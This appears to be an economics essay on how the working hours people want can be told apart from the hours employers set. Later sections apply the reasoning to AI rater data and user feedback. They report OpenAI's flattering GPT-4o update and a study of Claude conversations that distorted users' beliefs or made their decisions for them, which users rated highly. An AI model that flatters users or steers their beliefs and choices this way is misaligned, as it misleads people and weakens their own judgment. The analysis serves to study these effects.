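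Lewis called the set of available wage-and-hours packages the "market equalizing wage curve". Its shape depends on both employers and workers, so Pencavel argues that a plot of hours against wages normally doesn't show the preferences of either group alone. Lewis published this version in a Spanish-language journal, and an English version circulated for decades. Lewis's analysis became the basis of an influential theory of how prices reflect the features of goods and jobs, but it had almost no effect on research into hours.

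The assumption that employers are indifferent to individual hours requires a worker's fortieth hour to produce as much as the twentieth. Pencavel cites a study of 20 American manufacturing industries by DeBeaumont and Singell, who found that in 16 of them output rose significantly less than in proportion to hours per worker. Employers also fought hard against shorter working days, which they had little reason to do if they could replace the lost hours at no cost by hiring more people.

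### Evidence that could separate the two sides

To separate the supply of hours from the demand for them, economists look for a variable that affects only one side. The assumption that it doesn't affect the other is called an exclusion restriction, and Pencavel uses two. Income from savings or an inheritance should make a worker want shorter hours without giving the employer a reason to shorten them. A higher price for the firm's product gives the employer a reason to want longer hours, but it doesn't change how many hours the worker wants to work at a given wage.

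The evidence on other income does not favour the workers' equation. Kosters studied 8,467 husbands and found that 10% more income from other sources was associated with working about 0.1% fewer hours, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. He also acknowledged leaving out regressions in which extra income was associated with longer hours. Later studies found that unexpected inheritances led some people to stop working but rarely changed the hours of those who kept working.

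We would expect that last pattern if employers set schedules, because employees can retire without their employer's agreement but often need it to work 33 hours. The pattern doesn't prove this, since surveys measure income from savings badly, and people who like working may also have saved more, which would hide the effect.

For the product price, Pencavel uses records from 1968 to 1986 on 27 plywood mills in Washington State with ordinary outside owners. The mills sold plywood at prices set in international markets and paid wages set by collective agreements, so a single mill had little influence on either. With the wage held constant, annual hours were about 5% longer when the plywood price was 10% higher, and about 2% shorter when the log price was 10% higher. Employees had no obvious reason to want longer hours because plywood was expensive and logs were cheap. Everyone in a mill also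 worked the same number of hours in a given year.

Washington also had plywood mills that the workers owned and managed. In 11 of these, hours rose by about 2% when the price of plywood rose by 10% relative to consumer prices. These workers set their own hours and kept the proceeds, so a higher price worked like a raise. A link between product prices and hours is therefore evidence of an employer's influence only when someone other than the workers keeps the extra revenue.

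Evidence from one industry cannot answer the question for the whole economy, but Sherwin Rosen estimated both the supply and demand equations across industries in 1969 and also concluded that "demand seems to fit the data better than supply". Employers also tend to cut hours early in a downturn, when unsold goods pile up and orders weaken. Those cuts fall more heavily on low-paid, unskilled workers, so the relationship between hours and wages in a survey may depend on whether it was conducted in a boom or a recession.

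### What a mixture can hide

Most datasets combine many kinds of workplace. Suppose that a share λ of workers have hours that follow their employers' equation and the rest have hours that follow their own. Let α be the percentage change in hours that employers want when the wage rises by 1%, and β the change that workers want. The fitted line then has the slope

δ = λα + (1 − λ)β

Suppose that men and women have identical preferences, with β = 0.2, and α is −0.4 for everyone. If employers set the hours of 20% of women, the estimate for women is 0.08. If they set the hours of 50% of men, the estimate for men is −0.10. An economist who read both estimates as preferences would conclude that women want to work more when their wages rise and men want to work less, although their preferences are the same.

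Studies often find a positive slope for women and a lower, sometimes negative slope for men. Pencavel suggests that differences in λ could contribute. About 17% of employed men worked in production, transport and moving jobs, compared with 5% of women, and such jobs may leave less room for individual schedules. This is a guess, as he acknowledges, because nobody has measured λ, but the usual interpretation also relies on a guess, that λ is zero.

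Pencavel finds much of the older research plausible, and he accepts that American workers took some of their rising pay as shorter hours. He thinks they did so partly through unions and laws, which put workers' preferences into effect. Laws and unions can also help when each worker would like shorter hours but would lose out by cutting back alone.

### The rat race

In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described how people can end up working harder than any of them would like. Workers on a production line share the rewards of their joint output. The employer can't tell which of them are inclined to work hard, and pays them all the same. The hard workers would rather not share a line with the others. The employer can keep the others away by running the line faster than even the hard workers find comfortable, at a speed the others can't bear.

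*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied this idea to large American law firms. Young lawyers start as salaried associates and hope to become partners, who own the firm and share its income. If 50 partners share equally, one who brings in an extra 1,000 dollars keeps only 20 dollars. Partners therefore have little financial reason to work hard, so they want to promote people who will work hard anyway. They can't observe this inclination directly, but they can see how many hours an associate bills to clients.

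A simple example shows how basing promotion on hours pushes hours up. Suppose all associates would choose to work 45 hours a week if hours did not affect promotion. Each weekly hour beyond 45, kept up over their years as associates, takes away free time that driven associates value at 20,000 dollars and less driven ones at 40,000. Both groups value becoming a partner at 600,000 dollars. If the partners promote only people who work at least 60 hours, the less driven associates gain nothing by competing, because they value the free time they would lose at the full 600,000. The driven associates would lose free time they value at only 300,000, so they work 60 hours.

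An analyst can correctly tell who is more driven from the record of 60 hours, but that figure is 15 hours a week more than these associates want to work. The analyst could rank people correctly by their willingness to work and still be badly wrong about how much work any of them would choose.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor surveyed two large East Coast law firms. In a later review of research on incentives, Rebitzer and Taylor report that most associates said they would prefer shorter hours with a correspondingly lower salary, but their willingness to cut back depended on the hours their colleagues worked. Partners treated long hours as a sign of motivation when they decided on promotions. Kőszegi and Li's *Drive and Talent* adds that 51% of partners in the same survey rated ambition for success in the profession as at least "very important" for promotion. It also notes that law firms usually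 had no explicit hours requirement, and that those with one expected associates to work much more. An associate who worked only the official minimum would have broken no rule but might have damaged their chances of promotion.

The evidence fits the theory well but comes from only two firms. A larger but unscientific online survey, for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, points in the same direction. Of 2,377 associates, most of whom had practised for five years or fewer, 84.2% said they would accept lower pay for a lower billable-hours requirement. A Los Angeles lawyer whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year, for a starting salary of $145,000, replied that its recruits mostly wanted top pay and engaging work. Both could be right, since lawyers who choose such a firm may want the salary and still wish it came with fewer hours.

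### Other reasons for long hours

Long hours can help someone win a promotion without signalling anything about their character. In *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) hired students to test a tablet program for a professor. The job was a one-off, so the students had no reputation to build. Each earned 25 dollars for working at least ten minutes and completing a short questionnaire, and could work for up to 40 minutes. In some rooms, the four students also competed for a 30-dollar prize for the highest output.

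Of the students on fixed pay, 7% worked the full 40 minutes, compared with 55% of those competing for the prize. Time and effort rose by more than 80% with the prize. The students did not know about the prize when they took the job, so the difference did not come from competitive people choosing competitive work.

Miller and colleagues also paid some students for each unit of output, at a rate chosen to cost the employer about the same as the prize. These students worked about as much as the ones who competed, so a researcher cannot tell from working time alone which incentive a student faced. With pay per unit, a student who works longer earns more, as in the textbook model. With a single prize, a student who works longer improves their chance of winning only by reducing the others' chances, so all four might gladly agree to stop early if they could trust one another.

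*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) explains the long hours more favourably. In its model, no one knows whether new associates have the talent to be partners, including the associates themselves. Heavy workloads help everyone find out sooner. The long hours are a kind of audition and need not be wasteful.

Barlevy and Neal find that, among lawyers with about ten years' experience in private firms, those who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, though their hourly earnings often rise. This suggests that they had worked the earlier hours partly for a chance at partnership, since such a large change would be surprising if hours mainly reflected a stable taste for work. The finding fits both the theory that long hours reveal talent and the theory that they signal drive, so it does not show which is right.

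Comparisons between cities are similarly ambiguous. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* reports that American professionals work longer where more people in their occupation work nearby, while non-professionals work less. Young professionals respond especially strongly to the presence of rivals. Competition could be pushing them to work longer, but hard-working people may also move to big cities or be more productive there.

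### Constraints, signals and norms

Suppose three lawyers, Ana, Ben and Clara, each work 60 hours a week. Ana's firm dismisses anyone who works less, and she cannot find another job. Ben's firm has no minimum, but he stays late because the partners notice who leaves early. Clara defends tenants against eviction and would work the same hours even if nobody counted them, because she believes her clients need the time.

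Ana faces an hours constraint and Ben is sending a signal, so in both cases the 60 hours overstate how much they want to work. Clara follows a norm she endorses. She might enjoy a shorter week, but her hours may be a fair record of what she values. An economist who removed every social influence from the data would estimate Ben's preferences more accurately but lose information about what Clara values.

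Two questions would help to tell them apart. Would they cut their hours if the firm allowed it but their colleagues carried on as before? Would they cut them if everyone else did too? Ana would say yes to both, Ben only to the second and Clara to neither. The associates in the law-firm survey resembled Ben, because their answers depended on what colleagues did. But a lawyer who simply did not want to leave extra work for others might answer the same way.

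It is hard to tell whether people endorse a norm they follow, as the students on fixed pay in the tablet experiment show. More than 58% of them worked beyond 11 minutes, though the extra time earned them nothing. Miller and colleagues had explained why the work was useful and asked the students to stay as long as they could. Some may have stayed because they wanted to help, and others because they felt awkward about leaving early.

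### Whose preferences do raters record?

AI training has the same identification problem. Paid raters judge responses for a developer that tells them what to look for, so each pick may reflect the rater's own opinion, the developer's instructions or both.

Suppose the guidelines favour the blunt reply to the user who is panicking about a presentation, while raters left to themselves would pick the warmer one 70% of the time. If half the picks follow the guidelines and half follow the raters' own taste, the warmer reply wins 35% of the time. It would win just as often if every rater ignored the guidelines and they picked the warmer reply only 35% of the time. The reward model would learn the same scores in both cases. Lambert's open question about whose values professional raters follow is in effect a question about the size of λ.

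OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that InstructGPT was partly aligned to their own preferences, because they had written the raters' instructions. They also selected the raters, about 40 contractors, partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own. They told the raters to put helpfulness to the user first when goals conflicted in producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater could therefore judge the same pair of responses differently at the two stages without having changed their mind.

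Checking whether raters agree can create a pressure similar to the rat race. Suppose a rater sees a factual error in the more confident of two responses, but expects most other raters to miss it. If the developer drops raters who often disagree with the majority, the rater picks the confident response anyway to avoid being dropped, much as Ben stays late because his colleagues do. High agreement might then mean that raters share a sound judgment, or only that they are good at guessing one another's picks. Checking raters against experts' answers avoids this guessing, but makes the experts' preferences part of the data.

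Pay can affect both how raters work and who does the work. Rebitzer and Taylor describe a study of the windshield company Safelite, which began to pay its installers for each job instead of a fixed amount. Many worked faster, some who disliked the new system left, and others joined because they liked it. Paying raters for each comparison could likewise speed up their work and change who does it. The risk to quality may be greater than with windshields, because a careless choice leaves no visible sign like the leak from a badly fitted windshield.

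Audits have a similar weakness. Rebitzer and Taylor also cite research on Chicago schools, where high-stakes tests led teachers to put more effort into the skills tested and less into science and social studies. If an employer's audits mainly check for formatting problems and obvious rule-breaking, raters have a reason to look for those first and spend less time checking whether the answer is true.

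Developers can study these effects more easily than labour economists. Pencavel had to rely on changes in plywood prices to shift what employers wanted, whereas a developer can change its guidelines for a random half of its raters. If 65% of the raters told to favour short answers pick the shorter response, compared with 40% of the others, the instruction accounts for the 25-percentage-point difference. The 40% is not a pure measure of personal taste, because paid raters may guess what the company likes even without instructions. Giving the same guidelines to different groups would show how much the choice of raters matters.

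The comparison with working hours is limited because a longer week takes free time away from the worker, whereas a rater who follows a guideline loses nothing by picking the blunt reply. Developers may also have good reasons to want their guidelines followed. A rater who enjoys flattery should still mark down a flattering answer if the guidelines say so, and a rater with mistaken beliefs about medicine should defer to a medical guideline. In these cases a high λ is desirable, and the rater's personal taste is the source of error.

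If a developer instructs raters to favour cautious answers and the reward model then scores cautious answers highly, the scores show that the raters followed the instructions. They are not evidence that the public prefers caution, so the developer cannot use them to defend the instructions to users who find the system too cautious.

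## What leaving, staying and returning reveal

Workers whose employers set their hours can still quit. Suppose a cashier who works 25 hours a week leaves for a shop across the road that offers 35 hours at the same wage. The move shows that the cashier prefers the second job, though not how many hours the cashier would ideally work. It also removes part of the choice-set problem, because an economist can be fairly sure that both jobs were available. The cashier also knew from experience what the first job was like.

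Staying is weaker evidence. A cashier who stays at 25 hours may like the job or may never have had a better offer.

### Ranking employers by who moves where

Lachowska and colleagues used moves between employers to estimate how far workers are from the hours they want. Their data come from Washington State, where employers must report each worker's paid hours every quarter because the state uses them to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. The main sample covers about 3.7 million workers and 168,000 employers between 2002 and 2014.

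The researchers first split each person's hours into parts:

log(hours) = worker part + employer part + year part + remainder

People who change employers make this split possible. If most people's hours rise when they join a certain firm, the model attributes the increase to the firm. The worker part is whatever stays with a person from job to job. Differences between employers account for about 27% of the variation in log hours, and differences between workers for only 7%. Much of the rest is variation within the same job over time, which also seems to come more from employers than from workers.

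One check supports the split. Workers who move from a short-hours workplace to a long-hours one gain about as many hours as workers moving the other way lose. The pattern is similar when both workplaces pay about the same, so they are probably adapting to a new schedule rather than responding to a new wage.

The correlation between the worker and employer parts is only 0.05. It would be much higher if people who liked long weeks found employers who wanted long weeks. Workers with less education are especially likely to have a long-hours worker part but a short-hours employer. Lachowska and colleagues interpret the worker part as a preference, partly because it explains about 65% of the difference in hours between men and women. This is plausible but not certain, since a parent who has to collect children at three o'clock also has that limit in every job.

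The next step was to rank employers with PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. A web page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. The economist Isaac Sorkin adapted the idea to jobs, so that an employer ranks highly if it attracts workers from other highly ranked employers and loses few of its own. The value v of employer j solves

exp(v_j) = sum over other employers k of [(moves from k to j) / (all moves out of j)] × exp(v_k)

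Suppose there are only two employers, and 30 workers move from B to A while 10 move from A to B. Then exp(v_A) is three times exp(v_B), and 75% of the workers who move between them go to A. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with employers in place of AI responses. With many employers, each value depends on the others, so a computer has to solve for all of them together. Lachowska and colleagues used about 4.9 million moves and adjusted the ranking for employers' size and how intensively they recruit.

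### From the ranking to the MRS

The researchers then compared employers in the same sector to estimate how an employer's value varied with its wages and hours. Employers with 1% higher wages had values about 0.070 higher, and employers with 1% longer hours at the same wage had values about 0.055 higher.

Either change raises weekly earnings by 1%, but the longer hours take up time. The difference between the two figures, 0.015, therefore measures how much the worker values that time. Dividing it by 0.070 gives the MRS as a share of the wage, about 0.21. If workers already had the hours they wanted, slightly longer hours would add nothing to an employer's value, and the ratio would be 1. Long-hours employers tend to spend more on benefits such as health insurance, and allowing for this raises the ratio to 0.31.

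A ratio below 1 means that workers are underworked and would accept less than their current wage for an extra hour. A worker who earns 20 dollars an hour and has a ratio of 0.31 would work another hour for about 6 dollars.

The overall ratio is low partly because young people, who are often still looking for a stable job, make so many of the moves. The ratio is 0.5 to 0.6 for prime-age workers and close to 1 for workers aged 56 to 60. Lachowska and colleagues also give the prime-age range in the version published in *Econometrica* in May 2026. The exact prime-age figure is less certain than the conclusion that it is below 1, because one estimate in the 2024 working paper, for everyone aged 30 to 50, is only 0.36.

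The MRS measures what one more hour is worth to workers, but not how many more hours they want. To estimate that, the researchers sorted employers into ten groups by wage and ten by hours, then found the hours group with the highest value at each wage level. Actual hours differed from these ideal hours by about 15% on average, and were usually too short. At their actual hours, the average worker would need a 12% higher wage to be as well off as with the ideal hours.

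A rough calculation shows how these figures fit together. Suppose someone earning 20 dollars an hour wants 40 hours but gets 34, which is 15% less. If the worker values each of those missing hours as free time at 6 dollars, the net loss is 14 dollars an hour, or 84 dollars a week. That is about 12% of the worker's weekly pay of 680 dollars. Fitting a smooth curve instead of sorting employers into groups gives 32%, so 12% may be too low.

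Workers at low-wage employers are the most constrained. The necessary wage rise is 13.8% in both retail and food and accommodation, compared with about 4.4% in utilities. Men and people without a college degree are particularly likely to work fewer hours than they want. Workers in transport and warehousing, however, would on average prefer slightly shorter hours.

These results look very different from the German survey, in which full-time workers wanted about five hours less a week. But the Washington data include many part-timers, and the average week was only 35 hours. Mas and Pallais's job applicants fit both patterns, since they needed little extra pay to go from 20 hours to 40 but much more to go beyond 40. The method also matters, because survey answers about desired hours depend on how the question is worded.

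### Testing the assumptions

The ranking makes sense only if workers chose to move. Lachowska and colleagues count a move as voluntary if the worker changes employers without a whole calendar quarter of no earnings in between. A cashier who loses a job in May and finds another in June would be counted as moving voluntarily. If short-hours employers lay off more people, some of those layoffs will look like evidence that workers dislike short hours. To allow for this, the researchers added a measure of how likely each employer's workers were to stay in employment. The ratio rose only from 0.31 to 0.36, so job insecurity seems to explain a small part of the result.

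Long-hours employers may also be better places to work in other ways. The researchers checked this with a separate national survey of 97 job features. For 81 of them, including prospects for promotion, they found no statistically significant link with hours. The other 16 were mixed. People with longer hours were more often able to use their own ideas, for instance, but reported more stress and less trust in management. Most of these comparisons used fewer than 1,400 people, so they could have missed moderate differences. Still, the unmeasured advantages of long-hours jobs would have to be large to bring the ratio up to 1.

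The hardest assumption to test is that people who move want the same things as people who stay. Someone who is happy with 25 hours and never changes jobs contributes no moves to the ranking, so the ratio for all workers could be closer to 1 than estimated. Lachowska and colleagues produced separate rankings for men and women, which had a correlation of about 0.95, and for people with and without a college education. The wage rises needed to compensate workers were similar across these groups, but all these rankings used only people who moved.

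### Fast and slow signals from AI users

AI users leave evidence at different times too, and they usually know more about the quality of an answer later on.

| Signal | When the developer sees it | What the user may know by then | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Within seconds or minutes | How the answer reads | Flattery |
| Longer session | The same day | Whether the exchange is absorbing | The system keeps failing, or the user finds it hard to stop |
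| Return next month | After weeks | Whether earlier advice worked | Habit, or a subscription already paid for |
| Switch to a rival | After weeks or months | How the old service performs | Price, or an employer's choice of software |

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 partly because it gave more weight to fast signals from trial users than to its expert testers' doubts. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and none of the standard launch tests measured flattery. The release was completed on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. Fully withdrawing the update then took about a day.

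OpenAI wrote in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short trial can't show whether someone who enjoyed a flattering answer about quitting their job will still be glad of it a month later. Fast feedback still had some use. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it monitored user feedback, among other information, in the days after the launch. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems like sycophancy even when trial results look good.

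Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Claude, the AI system made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used an AI classifier to check more than 500,000 user-rated conversations for three risks: that Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values, such as what to write to a partner during an argument. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

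The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that did not fit them. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

The low ratings in the second group are to be expected, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of its signs. The result for false beliefs is more worrying, because people who do not know they have been misled have no reason to give a bad rating. Asking them again a month later would help only if they had found out by then.

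The study has other limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Regret was visible only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so the study probably underestimates how often users acted against their values. Sharma and colleagues found signs of this in 0.018% of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

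They also tested whether a reward model would make the problem worse. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit risky responses, they generated up to 32 responses and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This made little difference to the share of risky responses. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, did not favour the risky conversations that users seemed to prefer, but it did not correct for that preference either.

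### Why a long session can be a bad sign

Some people regret the time they spend on an app even though nobody made them stay. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain this with a model of a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The forward-looking self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones in the model, decides whether to visit the platform.

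The user sees one item after another. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. There is also a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. The expected length of a session, in items, is

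T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the user is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants. The second covers the items the user consumes after having had enough, each of which wastes time worth W. If S would be negative, the forward-looking self stays away, so both T and S are zero.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The platform can lengthen its sessions in two ways.

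| Content | q | p | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.857 | 0 | 7 items | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.667 | 7 items | 0.5 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 items | 0 |

The first two changes both lengthen the session from five items to seven, but one makes the user better off and the other much worse off. A platform that measured only session length could not distinguish them. If it kept making the content harder to put down, sessions would grow to 7.5 items, at which point the user would gain nothing from visiting. Beyond that point, the user would suddenly quit.

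Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. Suppose v rises by 0.8 × p as the content becomes more moreish. The user's benefit then grows from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. Beyond that it falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 11 items. A platform that maximised session length would make its content much more moreish than is best for the user.

### Learning from return visits

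In this model, the decision to come back is better evidence than the length of a session, because the forward-looking self makes that decision. But a single return shows only that the user expects a visit to be better than nothing, much as the 32-hour worker who accepted a 40-hour job showed only that it was better than no job.

How often people return can reveal more, because they are busier on some days than others. Suppose that on a busy day W rises to 1.2. A visit to the platform with the more interesting content is still worth 2.1, but a visit to the one that is harder to put down would be worth −0.9, so the user visits only the first. The two platforms have equally long sessions on quiet days, but the better one gets more visits.

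A developer could therefore train a recommender, a system that chooses what to show each user, to increase return visits instead of session length. The main difficulty is that any of hundreds of items or answers could have caused a return next month, whereas a thumbs-up belongs to a particular conversation. The developer could instead give two versions of the system to random groups of users and compare how many return. If 40% return to one version and 41% to the other, the developer would need roughly 38,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company can run tests this large for a few versions of a product, but not for every pair of responses, so return visits are better suited to checking a finished system than to replacing raters' picks.

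Return visits can also understate how well an AI system served someone. A person who gets excellent advice on a tenancy dispute may have no reason to come back. Many people need an AI system only occasionally, unlike a job, which most workers need every month.

### Habit, dependence and the cost of leaving

Workers often stay in jobs they don't like because finding another takes time and the next one may be worse. Lachowska and colleagues argue that such barriers let employers with plainly worse pay and hours keep their staff. AI users face barriers too. They may have saved conversations and custom instructions they can't easily take with them, or an employer that pays for only one system.

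A user who switches to a rival has overcome these barriers, so switching should be stronger evidence than staying, as it is with jobs. But AI developers can't track switching as well as labour economists can. Washington's records cover most of the state's employers, so the economists could see where workers went. An AI company sees only a drop in someone's use. That person may have moved to a rival, started using both products, or finished the project they needed help with.

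Even a complete record of switches between AI systems might show which system people preferred, but not whether they liked its tone. Lachowska and colleagues could separate the value of hours from the value of wages because they compared more than 57,000 employers. But only a few AI systems are widely used, and they differ in price, speed, accuracy and tone all at once.

Dependence is a harder problem than switching costs, because a user who wants to leave may be unable to. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude compulsively about many parts of their lives and kept returning after saying they would manage alone. Some worried about running out of messages. In a record of return visits, these users would look like the most satisfied customers. Kleinberg and colleagues' model does not cover this case, because they assume that the forward-looking self can always decide not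 to visit and that earlier visits do not change what the user wants. They also cite experiments in which people persuaded to stay off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

A developer could measure how much the difficulty of switching keeps users from leaving by offering a random group of them an easy way to take their saved conversations and instructions to a rival. If many more of them left than in a comparison group, that difficulty had been keeping people there. The offer would reveal little about dependence, because a dependent user might ignore it or take the same habit to the rival.

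## How question wording changes what people say they want

Records of who left and who stayed show which job or AI system people preferred overall. Researchers usually have to ask people what they would change about it, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### The German panel question

The finding that German full-time workers want a week about five hours shorter comes from the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed the same households since 1984. Its question about desired hours opens with "If you could choose your own working hours", which tells people to ignore what their employer allows. It then reminds them that "your income would change according to the number of hours", so that people don't ask for a shorter week on full pay. It ends with "How many hours would you want to work?", and people answer with a number.

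Jarosch and colleagues analysed the 2019 answers of 8,388 full-time employees. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours than they worked, nearly a quarter wanted exactly the hours they had, and fewer than one in ten wanted more. The gap was largest among people who worked 50 hours or more a week, who wanted to cut over ten hours on average.

The question leaves open how much income would change. Jarosch and colleagues assume that people imagine pay changing in proportion to hours, but some may read the question differently. A worker who fears that a 10% shorter week would cost 15% of their pay will probably ask for a smaller cut in hours, and a worker who overlooks the words about income will probably ask for a larger one.

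### From hours to euros

The assumption matters because Jarosch and colleagues use the answers to calculate what the hours gap costs workers. In their model, a worker with hourly wage w who works h hours has the utility

U = log(w × h) − β × h³/3

where β measures how much the worker dislikes long hours. Utility is highest when h³ equals 1/β, so the worker's stated desired hours, h\*, are enough to work out β. The MRS at the worker's actual hours is then w × (h/h\*)³.

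Suppose someone takes home 12 euros an hour, works 45 hours a week and wants to work 40. Their marginal rate of substitution (MRS) between income and free time is about 17 euros an hour, and they would give up about 11 euros a week to work 40 hours. If they worked 50 hours and wanted 40, they would give up about 43 euros. Doubling the gap almost quadruples the amount, so a minority with large gaps accounts for much of the total. In the German data, the average worker would give up 28.2 euros a week to work their desired hours, but the median worker would give up only 7.9 euros.

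Jarosch and colleagues also estimate that a legal limit of about 37 hours a week would benefit workers most, with a gain worth 0.8% to 1.6% of GDP. That estimate leaves out lost tax revenue and lower returns to owners of capital. When they include these losses and assume that shorter hours don't make workers more productive per hour, any limit below 43 hours does slightly more harm than good.

Small errors in the survey answers change these figures a lot. If the worker on 45 hours said 40 but would be happiest with 43, the cost of the gap would be less than 2 euros a week instead of 11.

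### Americans who want longer hours

In April 2024, Jarosch and colleagues asked American workers a similar question, and explained with examples that pay would rise or fall by the same percentage as hours. More than 40% of full-time workers wanted longer hours, and slightly more than 20% wanted shorter ones. On average, they worked about 42 hours a week and wanted about 45.

Older American data show the same pattern. Special supplements to the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, covered hours preferences in May 1985 and May 2001. People could choose the same hours and money, fewer hours and less money, or more hours and more money. Golden and Gebreselassie report in *Overemployment mismatches* that 27% of nearly 43,000 workers in 2001 wanted more hours and 7% wanted fewer. The 1985 figures were almost identical.

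These answers agree in direction with Lachowska and colleagues' estimates from job moves in Washington State, so the contrast between Germany and the United States is not just between what people say and what they do.

British answers suggest that wording isn't the only influence on what people say they want. From 1991 to 2008, a British panel survey asked people whether they wanted fewer, more or the same hours at the same hourly pay, much like the American supplements. About 35% to 40% of full-time workers wanted fewer hours, and few wanted more. Only the American option of fewer hours mentioned that people would "earn less money", which may have put some Americans off. But this probably doesn't explain why so many more Americans wanted longer hours.

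The 2024 survey may exaggerate the difference, because Jarosch and colleagues dropped the top and bottom 10% of earners from the American sample but only the top and bottom 1% from the German one. High earners had the largest gaps in Germany. But the supplements, which don't have this problem, show an even smaller share of Americans who want fewer hours.

### Two German surveys that disagree

The strongest reason for caution about stated hours comes from two German surveys with very different results. In the 2015 microcensus, an official survey of about 1% of the population, 6.8% of workers wanted more hours and 2.5% wanted fewer. In the 2014 Socio-Economic Panel, 12.3% wanted more and 50.1% wanted fewer, twenty times the microcensus share. Holst and Bringmann (2017) present these figures in *Arbeitszeitwünsche von Beschäftigten* and ask how two respected surveys could differ so much.

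The slight differences in who the surveys cover explain little of the gap between their results. In *Working time, underemployment and overemployment in LFS and another German household survey*, Rengers (2019) compared workers aged 20 to 64 in 2015 and made the definitions as similar as possible. About 2.6% of workers in the microcensus still wanted fewer hours, compared with 57% in the panel. Both questionnaires mentioned that pay would change.

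The most important difference seems to be that the microcensus uses filter questions. It first asks whether people would like to work more, then asks those who say no whether they would like to work less. Only people who say yes to one of these questions give a number of hours. In the panel, everyone gives a number straight away.

A change in another survey shows how much a filter question can matter. From 2010 to 2013, interviewers for Families in Germany, a survey of parents, first asked whether people would rather reduce, increase or keep their hours. In 2014 the survey became part of the Socio-Economic Panel, and the same families answered the panel's question without that first question. According to Holst and Bringmann, the share of working parents who wanted shorter hours rose from 16.0% in 2013 to 52.6% in 2014, and the share who wanted longer hours rose from 14.0% to 20.6%. Among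 parents in the rest of the panel, whose question had not changed, the share who were content with their hours barely changed, from 23.8% to 24.8%. The rest of the families' questionnaire also became shorter in 2014, but that is unlikely to have had such a large effect on one answer.

Other German surveys fit the pattern. Tobsch, Matiaske and colleagues (2018), in *Mehr oder weniger arbeiten?*, compared four of them.

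| Survey | How people could say they were content | Wanted fewer hours | Wanted more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcensus, 2014 | Answer no to two filter questions | 2% | 7% |
| Institute for Employment Research, 2014 | Answer a similar filter question | 25% | 14% |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, 2015 | Tick a box instead of giving a number | 47% | 13% |
| Socio-Economic Panel, 2014 | Give a number equal to their current hours | 57% | 17% |

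The easier it was for people to say that they were content, the fewer of them wanted shorter hours. The filter does not explain all of the variation, because the surveys also covered different groups. For example, the microcensus included self-employed people, and the Institute for Employment Research left out very small workplaces.

### Why a filter question changes the answer

One explanation is that people don't bother to mention small gaps. Someone who works 41 hours and would ideally work 39 may tick "keep" if offered that option, but write 39 if asked for a number. Holst and Bringmann (2016), in *Arbeitszeitrealitäten und Arbeitszeitwünsche in Deutschland*, tested this by ignoring small gaps in the panel data. They had to ignore every gap of less than eight hours before the share of discontented parents fell to the level in the filtered survey, about a third. Few people would call eight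 hours, a whole working day, a small gap. Even then, nearly three-quarters of the discontented parents in the panel wanted fewer hours, compared with about half in the filtered survey.

Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people take the microcensus question to be about whether they are actually trying to change their hours, because it doesn't first ask them to imagine a free choice. This may be part of the explanation, but the survey of parents shows that there must be more to it. That survey's filter question began with the panel question's words about choosing your own hours, and about 70% of parents still preferred to keep the hours they had.

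Many people may also have no fixed number in mind until someone asks. Holst and Bringmann describe research in which some workers could imagine working shorter hours only if they changed jobs or retired. Others found it hard to separate their hours from other features of the job, such as interesting work or good career prospects. Such people can answer a filter question by saying they are broadly content, but if asked for a number, they have to work one out on the spot.

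The panel question is better suited to finding out what hours people would choose if employers gave them a free choice, which is what Jarosch and colleagues need for a study of legal limits. The filter question may be a better guide to how many people are unhappy enough to want a change. But reporting either figure as the share of Germans who want to work less, without giving the question, would mislead readers.

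### The baseline, the order and the mention of pay

To calculate an hours gap, researchers also have to decide what to compare desired hours with. Suppose a worker has a 38-hour contract, usually works 43 hours and wants to work 40. The worker is overworked by three hours compared with usual hours, but underworked by two compared with the contract.

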